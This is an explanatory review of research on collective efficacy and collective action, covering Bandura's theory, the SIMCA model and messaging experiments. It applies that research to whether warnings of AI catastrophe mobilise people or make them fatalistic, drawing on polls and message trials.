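# Collective efficacy and fatalism among people worried about AI risk

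## What is collective efficacy, and how is it supposed to lead people to act?

Collective efficacy is the shared belief of a group's members that they can reach a goal by acting together. The psychologist Albert Bandura developed the idea, and researchers who study protest now treat it as one of the main causes of collective action, meaning anything people do as members of a group to advance its aims, from signing a petition to marching. If the theory holds for people who fear that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could lead to catastrophe, fear alone will not move them to join campaigns such as PauseAI, which calls for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems. They also need to think that acting together can work. But the theory developed through research on causes such as tuition fees, farming, women's rights and, more recently, climate change. Almost nobody has measured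 collective efficacy among people worried about AI.

The theory is meant to explain why many people share a grievance but few of them act on it. *Collective Action* (Klandermans, 2015) notes that even mass mobilisation rarely involves more than a few per cent of a population. Between 2002 and 2010, 6 to 7% of people in 16 European countries told the European Social Survey that they had joined a lawful demonstration in the past year, and about a quarter said they had signed a petition. In the 1970s, sociologists argued that injustice alone could not explain protest, because nearly every society contains inequality and discrimination, yet most people do not rise up. *Believing That We Can Change Our World for the Better* (Hamann, Wullenkord and colleagues, 2024) attributes this inaction partly to many people's feeling that they, or their group, cannot make a difference.

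### From self-efficacy to collective efficacy

Bandura started with self-efficacy, an individual's belief that they can carry out a given action. In *Self-Efficacy Mechanism in Human Agency*, Bandura (1982) reported that people performed better and showed less emotional arousal when experimenters raised this belief. He thought self-efficacy could also help explain why some people sink into resignation after a failure. The belief is about ability, so someone may feel quite able to write to a member of parliament and still doubt that the letter will achieve anything. *Coaching for a Sustainability Transition*, a paper on student environmental projects, distinguishes a person's confidence in performing an action from their confidence in reaching an aim, such as a change in university policy.

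Bandura extended the idea to groups in *Exercise of Human Agency Through Collective Efficacy* (2000). People have little incentive to act unless they believe they can produce the effects they want, and they can't produce many of those effects alone. Sometimes they rely on someone with expertise or power to act for them, which Bandura called proxy agency. Otherwise they have to work together, and their incentive to act depends on what they believe the group can do.

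That belief is more than the sum of the members' confidence in themselves. Talented players may know that they make a poor team because they cannot work together. For Bandura, the belief exists only in the members' minds, not in a separate group mind, but it is about how they combine. Researchers can measure it by asking members how well they can do their own part and pooling the answers, or by asking them how well the group can do as a whole. Which works better depends on the task. The first method works well enough for a gymnastics team, whose score adds up separate performances. The second is better for a football team, because one weak player can make the whole team fail. Protest seems closer to football, since a march depends on organisers, turnout and some agreement about what to demand.

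Bandura expected a group's belief in its collective efficacy to affect how much effort members put in and how long they keep going when early attempts fail or meet resistance. In politics, he thought this belief combined with trust in the government to shape how people act. People who believe they can influence the government together use conventional channels if they trust it and turn to confrontation if they distrust it, while apathetic people have little faith that they can influence it.

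The *Agentic Developmental Theory* page of Albert Bandura's website traces individual efficacy to the example of others and to guided experience of succeeding at something difficult. Bandura's theory also includes persuasion, which he considered weaker than success. Personal and collective efficacy have similar sources, according to the site's *Organizational Behavior* page, so a group should gain confidence from its own past victories, from watching similar groups win and from people who persuade it that it can win. A movement with no victories has to offer other signs of strength. Klandermans lists turnout, membership, large donations and powerful allies.

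### How identity, injustice and efficacy fit together

To have confidence in a group's ability to bring about change, people must first feel part of the group and have a reason to want that change. *Toward an Integrative Social Identity Model of Collective Action* (van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears, 2008) combines these three factors in one model, usually known as SIMCA. Social identity, a person's sense of belonging to a group and caring about it, is at the centre of the model and leads to action by three paths.

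One path leads directly from group identity to action. People who identify strongly with a group adopt its norms, and when those norms favour protest, they feel an inner obligation to join in.

A sense of injustice can also lead people to act. People judge how well off they are by comparing themselves with others, and their identity determines whom they compare themselves with. A classic study of American soldiers found that military police, who were promoted slowly, were happier about promotion than men in the air corps, who were promoted quickly, because the police were not comparing themselves with airmen. When people see others treating their group unfairly, they may become angry on its behalf, and this anger motivates them more than just recognizing the unfairness does. In the 2008 data, felt injustice correlated with action at .49, and merely perceived injustice at .34.

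The remaining path is through collective efficacy. People who identify with a group expect more support from its other members. This makes them more confident that the group can get what it wants, so action looks worthwhile to them.

To test this, van Zomeren and colleagues pooled 182 effects, one from each independent sample. They classed the disadvantages people faced as structural, such as discrimination against women or ethnic minorities, or incidental, such as a new tax or a rise in tuition fees. The average correlations with collective action were as follows.

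| Predictor | All studies | Studies of behaviour only | Incidental disadvantage | Structural disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injustice | .35 | .21 | .41 | .28 |
| Efficacy | .34 | .25 | .39 | .25 |
| Identity | .38 | .30 | .40 | .39 |

By convention, a correlation of .10 is small, .30 medium and .50 large. If confidence and willingness to act both follow a bell curve, a correlation of .34 means that about 61 of every 100 people with above-average confidence in their group are also above average in willingness to act, compared with 39 of every 100 with below-average confidence. For behaviour, where the correlation is .25, the figures are about 58 and 42. So people with more confidence are more likely to act, but confidence is far from determining who does. These correlations are averages, and for efficacy, single studies ranged from about zero to .80. The efficacy row also combines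 questions about whether "we" can solve a problem with questions about political efficacy, the belief that action can change what governments do.

Most of the underlying studies surveyed people only once, so we can't tell from them whether confidence led people to protest or protesting made them confident. Experiments that try to raise efficacy can distinguish between these explanations.

Van Zomeren and colleagues estimated the strength of each path from 27 samples, with 3,084 people, that had measured identity, injustice and efficacy. Each figure is the change in one variable, in standard deviations, that goes with a change of one standard deviation in another while the rest of the model stays fixed. The direct path from identity to action was .21. The paths from identity to injustice and efficacy were .26 and .19, and the path from each of those to action was .28. Multiplying along the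 paths gives indirect effects of about .07 through injustice and .05 through efficacy, so less than a sixth of identity's total effect of roughly .34 passes through collective efficacy. Efficacy matters in its own right, but a strong sense of "us" raises it only slightly, so a campaign that builds loyalty will not necessarily convince its members that they can win.

Identifying with a social category, such as women, predicted action fairly well, with a correlation of .34. Politicised identity, which means identifying with a group defined by its struggle, such as the feminist movement, had a stronger correlation of .43. This is probably because being a feminist activist more or less consists of having views about protest and acting on them, while being a woman implies no particular view about protest. The comparison is therefore slightly circular, because people who already protest are the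 most likely to call themselves activists, and van Zomeren and colleagues themselves expected participation to politicise people.

### The free rider's arithmetic

Collective efficacy is an odd motive, because a group can be effective even when each member contributes very little to the result. Suppose 100,000 people campaign for a new law and together raise its chance of passing by 10 percentage points. Each person's average share of that increase is one in a million. If the law would be worth £10,000 to one supporter, her share of the effort is worth one penny to her, which is less than the bus fare to the march. She will also benefit from the law if it passes, whether or not she marched. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that rational people in her position will free-ride on others' efforts unless someone offers them a private reward for taking part or penalises them for staying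 away.

In the example, she may be certain that 100,000 people can shift the odds. That is strong collective efficacy, but it also gives her a reason to leave the campaign to them. Yet people with more confidence in their group are more likely to take part. To resolve this paradox, *Believing in "making a difference" to collective efforts* (2013) proposed participative efficacy, the belief that one's own participation adds something to the group's chance of success. Three correlational studies found that this belief independently predicted action. *The horror of today and the terror of tomorrow*, a study of climate activism, illustrates the difference between the two beliefs. It measures collective efficacy with the item "We can mitigate climate crisis together", and a companion item asks whether "I as an individual" can contribute to that.

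Passy and Giugni found something similar among members of a large organisation in the Swiss solidarity movement. How intensely members took part depended above all on whether an activist had recruited them and on how effective they thought their own contribution could be.

Such a belief is not always bad arithmetic, because one in a million is an average and people's shares differ. By the same calculation, an organiser who brings 500 others to the march has a share of one in 2,000. Klandermans notes that long-term activists often know that everyone else benefits from their work without helping, and carry on because they think nobody else will do it. Expectations about turnout also matter. If the supporter expects almost nobody to come, she will think the march pointless and stay at home, and if enough people reason like her, turnout will be as low as they expected.

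The figure of a penny also assumes that she counts only her own gain. If the law were worth £10 to each of 60 million people, and she cared about all of them, her one-in-a-million share would be worth £600. People who want to prevent a catastrophe for everyone may well reason this way, and for them the free-rider problem is much weaker than Olson's model implies.

Other people act without calculating whether it is worthwhile. Someone who thinks of herself as a member of the movement may march because that is what members do, and because staying home would let her friends down. She may also march out of anger, to confront those she blames. Klandermans describes a study of migrants in which feelings of efficacy strengthened anger and reduced fear; anger then encouraged participation and fear discouraged it.

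Moral conviction works differently again, because people who hold it feel bound to act when others violate it, whatever their own share of the result. *On conviction's collective consequences* (Van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears, 2012) defines it as a strong and absolute stance on a moral issue. In a survey of 90 Dutch student volunteers during a dispute over tuition fees, moral conviction correlated with willingness to act at .52. It also correlated with anger, with identification with the student union and, at .35, with collective efficacy, so conviction may give people hope as well as a sense of duty. The study cannot show which came first, because the students answered only one questionnaire.

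### Who is the "we"?

Most of this evidence comes from disadvantaged groups: women, gay men, ethnic minorities, and students facing higher fees. People outside these groups are often better off or make the decisions. The kind of AI catastrophe that PauseAI's supporters fear would harm everyone, including the developers. No group would come out ahead, so SIMCA's path through injustice would lack the comparison between groups that it usually starts from. People might still be angry at companies for imposing a danger on those who never agreed to it, but this is an inference from the theory that none of the studies above tested.

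Humanity is the obvious candidate for the "we", since the threat is to everyone. *From who we are to what we are willing to do* (Lucarini, Cocco and colleagues, 2025) also describes a model in which identifying with a larger, shared group helps minorities and majorities become allies. But humanity lacks some of the building blocks of a politicised identity, which Klandermans lists as shared grievances, a common enemy and a search for support from third parties. In particular, humanity has no third party to appeal to.

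People could also identify with the movement itself. Climate researchers often ask people how far they identify with climate activists. This kind of identification has the stronger link with action, but a young movement has few members, and most people who worry about AI have never thought of themselves as belonging to one. For them, SIMCA may have the causal order backwards. Lucarini and colleagues also describe a rival model in which a sense of injustice and a belief in joint action come first and lead people to see themselves as a group.

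The choice of group affects what collective efficacy means here. Humanity could halt the development of advanced AI if enough governments agreed, but a few thousand campaigners could not do so by themselves. The same person might therefore strongly agree or strongly disagree that "we" can stop it, depending on whom she has in mind. She might also think that humanity could stop but expect that it won't. This is pessimism rather than fatalism, which is the belief that the outcome will be the same whatever people do. A survey of people worried about AI would have to name the group, the action and the aim for its answers to mean much.

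## Does believing that joint action can work make people act?

Protesting can make people more confident in their group. Someone who marches among people who agree with her may go home with more faith in the cause. Watching a march can have the same effect. *The Cost of Climate Action* (2024) describes a 2019 study in which climate marches raised bystanders' collective efficacy. A friend in the movement could also cause both the confidence and the protest, by talking up the movement's chances and then bringing her along. In all these cases, confidence and protest would be correlated in a survey even if confidence had moved nobody to act.

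Surveys also tend to ask what people intend to do, and intending takes no effort. Agostini and van Zomeren (2021) analysed 403 samples in a larger successor to the 2008 meta-analysis behind SIMCA. Efficacy had an average correlation of .40 with intentions but only .24 with behaviour, which included people's own reports of what they had done. This means that about 63 of every 100 people with above-average confidence had above-average intentions, and about 58 were above average in what they did. Only seven of the 216 efficacy effects sorted by study design came from studies that allowed a causal reading. Those seven were no weaker than the rest, averaging .40, but with so few studies the true average could plausibly be anywhere from .24 to .54.

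Experiments give better evidence, because when researchers decide at random who reads that joint action works, any later difference in behaviour between the groups must come from what people read.

### A trial on the right to protest

Since 2022, three Acts of Parliament have widened police powers over protest in England and Wales, with little public pushback. In the UK, 83% of people support a general right to protest, but 73% believe protests seldom or never change anything. Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, tested what might persuade such people to defend the right. In *Messaging strategies to inspire public support for the right to protest*, Ostarek, Rogers and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 3,493 UK adults to read a short text with one of five framings, or a control text on an unrelated subject. They used more than 30 texts for each framing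 so that the result would not depend on one particular wording. Participants could then click through to a real petition or to a tool for contacting their MP.

| Framing | Message | Willingness to act, against control | Real click-throughs, against control | Attitudes to protest rights, against control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | Protest works, with concrete wins | Largest rise | Up about 2 points | Smallest rise |
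| Corporate power | Companies use the courts to shut down protest | Rise | No clear rise | Largest rise |
| Universal threat | Powers aimed at one cause can be turned on any | Rise | No clear rise | Rise |
| Injustice | Enforcement is unfair or excessive | No clear rise | No clear rise | Rise |
| Defensive rights | A basic right is under threat | No clear rise | No clear rise | Rise |

The efficacy text raised willingness to act the most, and it was the only text that changed what people did, though the change was small. If the six groups were equal in size, each had about 580 people, so a gain of 2 percentage points is about a dozen extra clicks. Ostarek and colleagues registered their plan in advance, which makes a fluke less likely, but a result that rests on a dozen people needs to be replicated. A click is also only a first step towards signing or writing. Still, a text costs very little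 to send, and the same gain among a million readers would mean about 20,000 more people taking that step.

The story about ordinary people winning had the largest effect on action and the smallest on attitudes. Most people already supported the right to protest. On this reading, they lacked a reason to think that defending it was worth the trouble, and the story gave them one without changing their view of the law very much. The corporate power text had the largest effect on attitudes, mainly by making people angry, but produced no clear rise in clicks.

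### What the 63% figure means

Ostarek and colleagues attribute about 63% of the efficacy text's effect to two changes in its readers. The readers came to believe more strongly that protest can make a difference, and to feel more strongly that the new laws could affect them personally.

Figures like this come from mediation analysis. In an invented example with a single belief, the text raises belief in protest by 0.5 points on some scale. Among people who read the same text, each extra point of belief goes with 0.2 extra points of willingness to act. Multiplying the two gives 0.10 points of willingness that seem to come through belief. If the text raises willingness by 0.16 points in total, belief accounts for about 63% of the effect. In the real trial, the 63% covers both changes together, not belief in protest alone.

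Only the 0.5 in this example comes from an experiment. Readers were assigned a text at random, so the text must have caused the rise in belief. But belief also varied among readers of the same text, and that variation was not random. A woman who has enjoyed marches since she was a student will probably think that protest works and also be willing to act, which raises the 0.2 even if her belief has no effect. Another reader may decide to sign first and then persuade herself that signing is useful. The text may also have given people hope or pride, and if these rise along with belief, the calculation counts their effects as effects of belief. So the trial gives good evidence that the text led people to act, and weaker evidence that it did so by changing what they believed.

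### Efficacy with and without emotion

A much larger study of climate messages has the same difficulty, because its efficacy message contained several elements. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 interventions among 31,324 US adults. The most consistently effective one combined collective efficacy with the emotional benefits of taking part. Goldwert and Vlasceanu describe its steps in the supplementary materials. Participants read that the Sunrise Movement, a climate campaign, had helped to advance climate policy, and that 80% of Americans believe in taking climate-friendly action, although many people put the figure at 60%. They watched a video about the energy of climate marches, recalled or imagined making a friend through activism, and read that taking action could make them happier.

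This package raised public advocacy, such as sharing a video or promising to attend a march, by 10 percentage points (0.30 standard deviations) over a control group. It raised political advocacy, such as signing a petition or writing to a representative, by 6 points (0.16 standard deviations). These are averages over several actions, some of them only promises, so the 10-point gain does not mean that 10 more people in every 100 went on a march. Such promises are also hard to trust, since 65% of the control group committed to attending climate marches, about ten times the share of Europeans who report joining any lawful demonstration in a given year.

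Goldwert and colleagues also looked separately at two actions people actually took during the study, and messages other than the efficacy package had the largest effect on each. A patriotic appeal to protect the American way of life did the most to get people to write a letter, which the researchers delivered, and an appeal to keep America's natural wonders pure increased donations the most. The second appeal was also statistically indistinguishable from the efficacy package on public and political advocacy. It is unclear how long any of the effects lasted, because only 25% of participants answered a second survey two weeks later.

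*Emotional Complexity Drives Collective Climate Action* reports a follow-up study with 1,986 US adults that varied the efficacy content and the emotional content independently. Goldwert and colleagues report that each contributed something, but the two together produced the largest gains in advocacy. In the main study, the package also did better than a message that paired efficacy with fear and one about the power of individual actions that had no emotional content. Confidence that a campaign can win seems to motivate people more when taking part also looks enjoyable.

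### Allies of Roma people

The Roma are among the most stigmatised minorities in Europe, and few non-Roma people campaign for their rights. In *Believing that social change is possible*, Urbiola, López-Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) tried to change that by raising confidence in what non-Roma allies could achieve together. Their materials named the group, the actions and the aim, so participants knew who "we" meant in the questions.

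In the first experiment, 397 Hungarians and 339 Spaniards read an invented press release. One version said allies' protests had a visible and lasting impact. The other dismissed them as useless and credited major change to high-ranking officials. People who read the encouraging version scored 5.14 out of 7 on collective efficacy, against 4.07 for the others, and 2.82 out of 5 on intentions to act, against 2.49. The gap was 0.73 standard deviations for belief and about 0.30 for intentions, so intentions rose by roughly 0.4 standard deviations for each standard deviation of belief. That is very close to Agostini and van Zomeren's correlation of .40, as we would expect if the correlation were largely causal. But the encouraging version also mentioned a cascade of other movements using similar strategies, which may have made joining in seem normal as well as effective.

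Again, the effect on people's actions was smaller than the effect on their intentions. About 53% of those who read the encouraging version chose to sign a petition, compared with 47% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment also had no neutral group, so it can't show whether good news encouraged people or bad news discouraged them.

A second experiment, with 454 people in Slovakia, added a group who read neutral facts from the census. This time intentions did not differ between the groups. But the press release had also changed people's beliefs much less, with a difference of only 0.30 standard deviations between the encouraging and discouraging versions. If intentions rose with beliefs at the rate seen in Hungary and Spain, that would raise intentions by about 0.12 standard deviations. To detect such a small change reliably, the researchers would have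 needed about a thousand people in each group, and they had about 150.

In a third experiment, with 382 Hungarians, Urbiola and colleagues removed any hint about how many others were taking part. People who read that allies achieve nothing had less confidence that joint action could work than the encouraged or neutral groups did, and lower confidence went with less collective action. Bad news about a movement may therefore lower confidence more than good news raises it.

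### When confidence rises and action does not

Other researchers have raised people's confidence and seen no overall change in what they intended to do. *A fight against all odds* (Dono, Ayanian and Tausch, 2025) reports two experiments on climate protest in the UK, with 169 and 267 people. Participants read mock news articles that combined real examples of successful or failed protests with comments from an invented expert. The articles changed beliefs about political efficacy by 0.61 and 0.69 standard deviations. Neither experiment found a statistically significant effect on intentions to join lawful protest, though the first was close to significance and the second was far from it. If the Hungarian and Spanish result held everywhere, intentions in the second experiment should have risen by about 0.28 standard deviations, and a sample of that size had a somewhat better than even chance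 of detecting such a rise. The result is therefore evidence against a strong general effect, but it doesn't rule out a modest one.

Dono and colleagues did find indirect effects. In the first experiment, good news about protest strengthened the belief that protesting builds the movement. In the second, it strengthened participative efficacy, the belief that one's own part matters. Both beliefs were associated with stronger intentions. The news may have had no overall effect because it also made some people less inclined to act. In the second experiment, people who did not identify strongly with the climate movement felt less obliged to act after reading that protest succeeds. This looks like free-riding, with people leaving the work to campaigners who seem to be winning. Strong identifiers showed no such drop. But the indirect effects rest on mediation analysis, which has the weaknesses described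 above, and they ran through a different belief in each experiment.

Two American experiments show even more plainly that a message can raise confidence without raising action. In *Efficacy and Action*, Anspach and Draguljić (2024) invented one charity that fought plastic waste and another that gave school supplies to poor children. They showed messages about the first to young adults and messages about the second to women. Messages about what young people or women could achieve raised collective efficacy, and people with more collective efficacy were more willing, in principle, to sign a petition. But when people got a real chance to sign, volunteer or donate, collective efficacy predicted only donations, and only in the school supplies study. There, the message about women raised donations by roughly 2 percentage points through collective efficacy, but the rest of its estimated effect was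 a fall of nearly 7 points. That fall could be chance, but the study shows no sign of an overall gain. In the plastic waste study, all the messages made people less likely to ask about volunteering once the analysis accounted for efficacy. Perhaps people disliked being asked by an unfamiliar charity.

Belief in political success may matter even less among committed activists. *Emotional responses to state repression predict collective climate action intentions* (Davies-Rommetveit, Douch and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,375 people on the mailing list of Extinction Rebellion UK, a climate movement known for civil disobedience. On average, respondents rated the movement's political efficacy at only 2.5 out of 5, yet their intentions to take lawful action averaged 4.1. Political efficacy did not predict those intentions once the researchers controlled for past participation, environmental concern,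 identification with the movement and two other kinds of efficacy.

Past participation is probably not the control that made the difference, because it was almost unrelated to political efficacy, with a correlation of .05. Davies-Rommetveit and colleagues show in their supplementary tables that political efficacy had a correlation of .61 with the belief that protest strengthens the movement. When two beliefs overlap that much, the regression estimate for political efficacy reflects only what it adds to the other belief. On its own, political efficacy had a small correlation of .17 with lawful intentions. The belief that protest strengthens the movement and participative efficacy both predicted those intentions after all the controls, though weakly. These activists may keep going because they think they are strengthening the movement, even when they doubt that the government will give in.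 The survey took place at one point in time and reached only people who had stayed on the list, so it provides little evidence about newcomers or those who had lost faith and left.

### Hope, and what people do without it

Low hope might explain some of the failures. In this research, efficacy is about what a group can do, while hope is about whether the situation can change at all. A student union may be well organised and still face a government that will never change its position. Cohen-Chen and van Zomeren (2018) argued that efficacy leads to action only when hope is high, which makes hope a moderator (a factor that changes the strength of another factor's effect). Urbiola and colleagues use this idea to explain their result in Slovakia, where they think people expected little improvement in relations with the Roma. This is reasonable, but they proposed it after seeing the result, and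 the small change in beliefs there would explain it just as well. If hope does matter in this way, praising a campaign's strength will do little to make fatalists act.

People without hope sometimes still act. The nothing-to-lose hypothesis, as Davies-Rommetveit and colleagues call it, is that people who stop believing in marches and petitions become more willing to break the rules, for instance by blocking roads or occupying buildings. Dono and colleagues cite a 2011 study in which people with less faith in political success were more inclined to extreme action, and they note that the evidence is clearer for violence than for peaceful disruption.

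Newer evidence gives little support to the hypothesis that people who lose faith in lawful protest turn to disruption. Davies-Rommetveit and colleagues predicted in advance that activists with low political efficacy would be more willing to take disruptive action, but did not find this. The simple correlation between efficacy and willingness was slightly positive, at .11. Having been surveilled, fined, arrested or jailed for protesting was a much better predictor. In Dono and colleagues' experiments, reading that protest fails did not make people significantly more willing to break the rules either. Agostini and van Zomeren found that efficacy correlated positively, at .31, even with measures that included violent action. Losing faith in lawful protest may push a few people towards disruption, but that doesn't seem to be the usual response.

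### How large and reliable is the effect?

Believing that joint action can work probably makes people somewhat more likely to act. The direction of the effect is better established than its size. Messages that succeeded typically raised intentions by 0.15 to 0.3 standard deviations, but several careful experiments found no overall change. The clearest gain in real acts from an efficacy message was 2 points, in the protest-rights trial. The petition in Hungary and Spain and the American charity offers produced no reliable gain. In a campaign, a good efficacy message would probably move at most a few people in every hundred.

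These experiments may understate the effect of confidence, because they tested a few minutes' reading on people who mostly had no connection with the cause. A member who has seen her own campaign win twice has much better grounds for confidence, and none of the experiments measured the effect of that experience. Every encouraging message also described a victory, real or invented, which is an advantage that a young movement may lack.

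## Do warnings of AI catastrophe make people fatalistic?

A warning that AI could kill everyone might lead some people to protest and convince others that there is no point in trying. Researchers have asked many people how worried they are about AI, and a few have tested which warnings would move people to act. But they have seldom asked how much difference people think action would make, so it is hard to tell whether frightened people have given up.

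### Expecting the worst and giving up

A person is pessimistic about AI if she thinks the risk of catastrophe is high both if nobody acts and if people act together. She is fatalistic if she thinks acting together would not change the risk.

| Risk if nobody acts | Risk if people act together | Pessimistic? | Fatalistic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | Yes | No |
| 90% | 90% | Yes | Yes |
| 10% | 10% | No | Yes |
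| 10% | 5% | No | No |

The person in the top row expects disaster even if people act, but she thinks that acting would cut the risk by 20 percentage points. If she cares about everyone alive, few things could be more worth her time than helping. The person who answers 10% both times is fairly relaxed, but she has no reason to sign a petition, because she thinks it wouldn't change the risk.

A single question about the chance of catastrophe cannot distinguish between these people. Suppose the woman in the top row thinks there is only a 10% chance that enough people will act. Her overall risk estimate is then 0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 90%, or 88%. A fatalist could also answer 88%. But if millions of people joined the campaign tomorrow, the woman's estimate would fall towards 70%, while the fatalist's would not change.

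### Why action can seem pointless

Some people think action is pointless because the technology seems inevitable. Devlin (2026), in *Down with AI doom*, blames this partly on technological determinism, the idea that technology arrives and society then adapts to it. Devlin, a professor of AI and society at King's College London, argues that this idea makes a choice look like a fact of nature and hides the people making it. Rivalry between countries can also make AI look inevitable. An American who expects China to build it anyway may think that stopping at home would achieve nothing. President Trump has used the fear of falling behind China to argue against slowing down.

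The opposing argument is that the pursuit of superintelligent AI involves very few people and machines. Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, points out that only a few thousand experts know how to pursue it, and that they need tens of billions of dollars' worth of extremely complex machines. Wiblin argues that the US government would have little difficulty stopping the race if that were its top priority. This answers people who think nobody could stop AI, but it is less useful to those who think the government could stop it and will never listen to them.

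The people in charge of AI can seem out of reach. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) draws on focus groups and surveys in which people saw AI as something that happens to them. Developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, according to 42% of people, while 33% thought they did. British attitudes look similar. Diffusion's *The UK AI Compass* describes a public that is wary of letting a handful of Silicon Valley companies shape the country's future and unsure whether it has any say.

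Others may believe that governments would respond to a large movement, but doubt that one will form. Such doubts can keep turnout low even when they are mistaken. Many Americans underestimate public support for climate-friendly action. They may also underestimate support for action on AI, though this is a guess based on the climate case.

Strictly speaking, only people who believe AI is unstoppable are fatalists. Someone who doubts that politicians or her neighbours will act still thinks action would help if it happened. But she may not campaign either, so a survey that counted only strict fatalists would miss many of the people who think campaigning is futile.

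### How worried and how powerless do people feel?

Worry about AI is widespread. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% of US adults think the pace is too fast, 27% think it is about right, and 8% think it is too slow. It also reports that about eight in ten say it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned about AI's potential threat to human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Pew Research Center found in June 2026 that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021.

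People can, however, be concerned without being pessimistic. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% has good reason to be concerned, and would probably say so to a pollster, but doesn't expect extinction to happen.

Pollsters ask about powerlessness much less often. *Pew research: Americans want AI out of their personal lives* summarises the closest survey, from 2025, in which 57% of Americans felt they had little or no control over how AI is used in their lives and 61% wanted more control. If that 57% and Quinnipiac's 73% described the same people at the same time, at least 30% of them would have to be both concerned about human survival and feel they had little or no control, because the two shares add up to 130%. Many people therefore probably feel both worried and powerless, but this does not show that the worry caused the powerlessness.

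Another problem with the Pew question is that it measures people's sense of control over AI in their own lives, rather than their beliefs about what people could achieve together. A man who cannot stop his employer from using a chatbot lacks that personal control, but he might still think that voters could force AI companies to slow down. A woman might switch off every AI feature on her phone and still feel helpless about superintelligence.

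Questions about politics are a little more relevant. Ortutay and Sanders report that few Americans think either main party has an advantage in handling AI, and that 67% disapprove of how Trump has handled it. In the UK, Global Government Forum reports that 89% of 1,928 adults polled in late 2025 wanted AI products held back until someone had proved them safe, even if this caused delays, and it describes a severe mismatch between the public's priorities and the government's. People who see such a mismatch may conclude either that the government does not listen or that it needs more pressure. Many Britons doubt that protest changes anything, which suggests that many would draw the first conclusion, but that doubt is about protest in general.

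### Which warnings do people say would move them?

On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which warnings about AI would most motivate them to act, for instance by signing a petition or writing to a politician. They tested 18 warnings, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk, which here mainly means extinction.

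They used a forced-choice method called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages picked at random, and the respondent had to choose the most and the least compelling. There were 18 messages in total, so each person saw each message three or four times on average. A message gets a high score if people often choose it as most compelling and rarely as least compelling, and a score near zero if they choose it about equally often as each.

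Of the six, jobs ranked first, children second, and existential risk last. Existential risk also ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, but it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

The method is good at finding preferences that rating scales hide, because people can't call everything very important. But it measures only how messages compare with one another. Participants had to pick the most and least compelling message in each set of four, even if all 18 messages, or none, would have persuaded them to sign a petition. The last-place finish of extinction messages therefore doesn't show that they put people off acting. To test that, the researchers would have needed to include a group who read nothing about AI and to ask everyone to sign a petition.

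Three messages are also too few to represent a theme reliably. One mental health message, about an AI therapist who made the speaker doubt what was real, lowered that theme's average. Without it, the theme scored about zero. Poor wording could have lowered the extinction messages' scores too, though Trippenbach and colleagues kept the messages similar in length and found that theme mattered more than style.

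All four researchers work for organisations that campaign or advise on policy. Trippenbach and Scala are at the Seismic Foundation, which looks for ways to mobilise the public on AI risk, and the other two are at Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They argue in the same paper that campaigners should begin with everyday harms, so it would be useful if someone with no strategy to recommend repeated the test.

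The jobs message won the contest between messages, but the focus groups suggest it may not give people a reason to organise. Participants cared deeply about their jobs, but they rarely connected the risk to politics and often thought it was up to them individually to retrain. This is very close to a lack of collective efficacy, because workers who think this way see nothing they can do together.

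### The British trial on AI harms

Social Change Lab, the group behind the protest-rights trial, planned to test which messages about AI lead people to act, as well as which they prefer. In a funding proposal on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to support, it described a "mobilization gap" between the majorities who worry about AI and the few who take part in campaigns. It planned to compare how messages about harms such as job losses, surveillance, AI warfare and extinction affect what people intend to do and what they actually do.

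The resulting trial, from March 2026, was randomised and registered in advance, and had 3,467 British participants. A forum post summarising it gives scores on an index of willingness to act. Environmental harms scored highest, at 100. Job losses scored 58, harms to relationships 38, and human extinction 14, the lowest score.

These scores may exaggerate the differences between harms. The top score is exactly 100, which suggests that the index rates each harm relative to the highest scorer. If so, the score of 14 for extinction does not mean that it moved a seventh as many people as environmental damage. Even if average willingness ranged only from 3.0 to 3.3 on a five-point scale, an index could turn that small difference into a large one. The order of the harms is more reliable than the size of the gaps between them.

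By the end of the trial, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. That figure includes everyone in the trial, so we can't tell from it how many signed after reading about extinction, but reading about AI harms clearly did not paralyse people in general.

Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. People were also more willing to act when the harm was already arriving and when they were concerned for others. The summary doesn't include a result for collective efficacy, so the low score for extinction doesn't show that people thought action was useless.

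### Four people who don't sign

A message test that only measures whether people sign a petition can't distinguish fatalists from others who don't sign. After reading that AI could wipe out humanity, people might not sign because they don't believe it, because they think it is decades away, or because they find it sad but have nobody to be angry with. Only those who don't sign because they are convinced that it is coming soon and that a petition won't stop it are fatalists.

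Disbelief probably explains some of the weak response. Trippenbach and colleagues cite several surveys in which both experts and the public considered catastrophic risks from AI unlikely. But disbelief can't be the full explanation, because many people say they are concerned about human survival. In experiments with 10,800 people in the US and UK, Hoes and Gilardi also found that stories about existential risk raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about more immediate harms.

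The British finding that current harms moved people more is consistent with the idea that distance in time matters. But climate campaigners have tried for years to make the harm feel closer, with inconsistent results, so a nearer date might not be enough to make people act.

The lack of anger is a better-supported explanation, because the British trial measured anger. It also fits SIMCA, in which a sense of injustice leads people to act collectively. A data centre that takes a town's water harms the residents but not its owner, whereas extinction would kill the owner too. An extinction message that made people angry at the companies might have quite different effects from one that only described the danger.

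Some people may also believe the warning but dislike the remedy. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a 2026 poll in which Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Someone with that view could refuse to sign a petition for a halt and still feel capable of influencing the government.

Low efficacy remains a plausible explanation, but Trippenbach and colleagues proposed three others: people avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth, and struggle to relate to dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of these explanations holds for AI.

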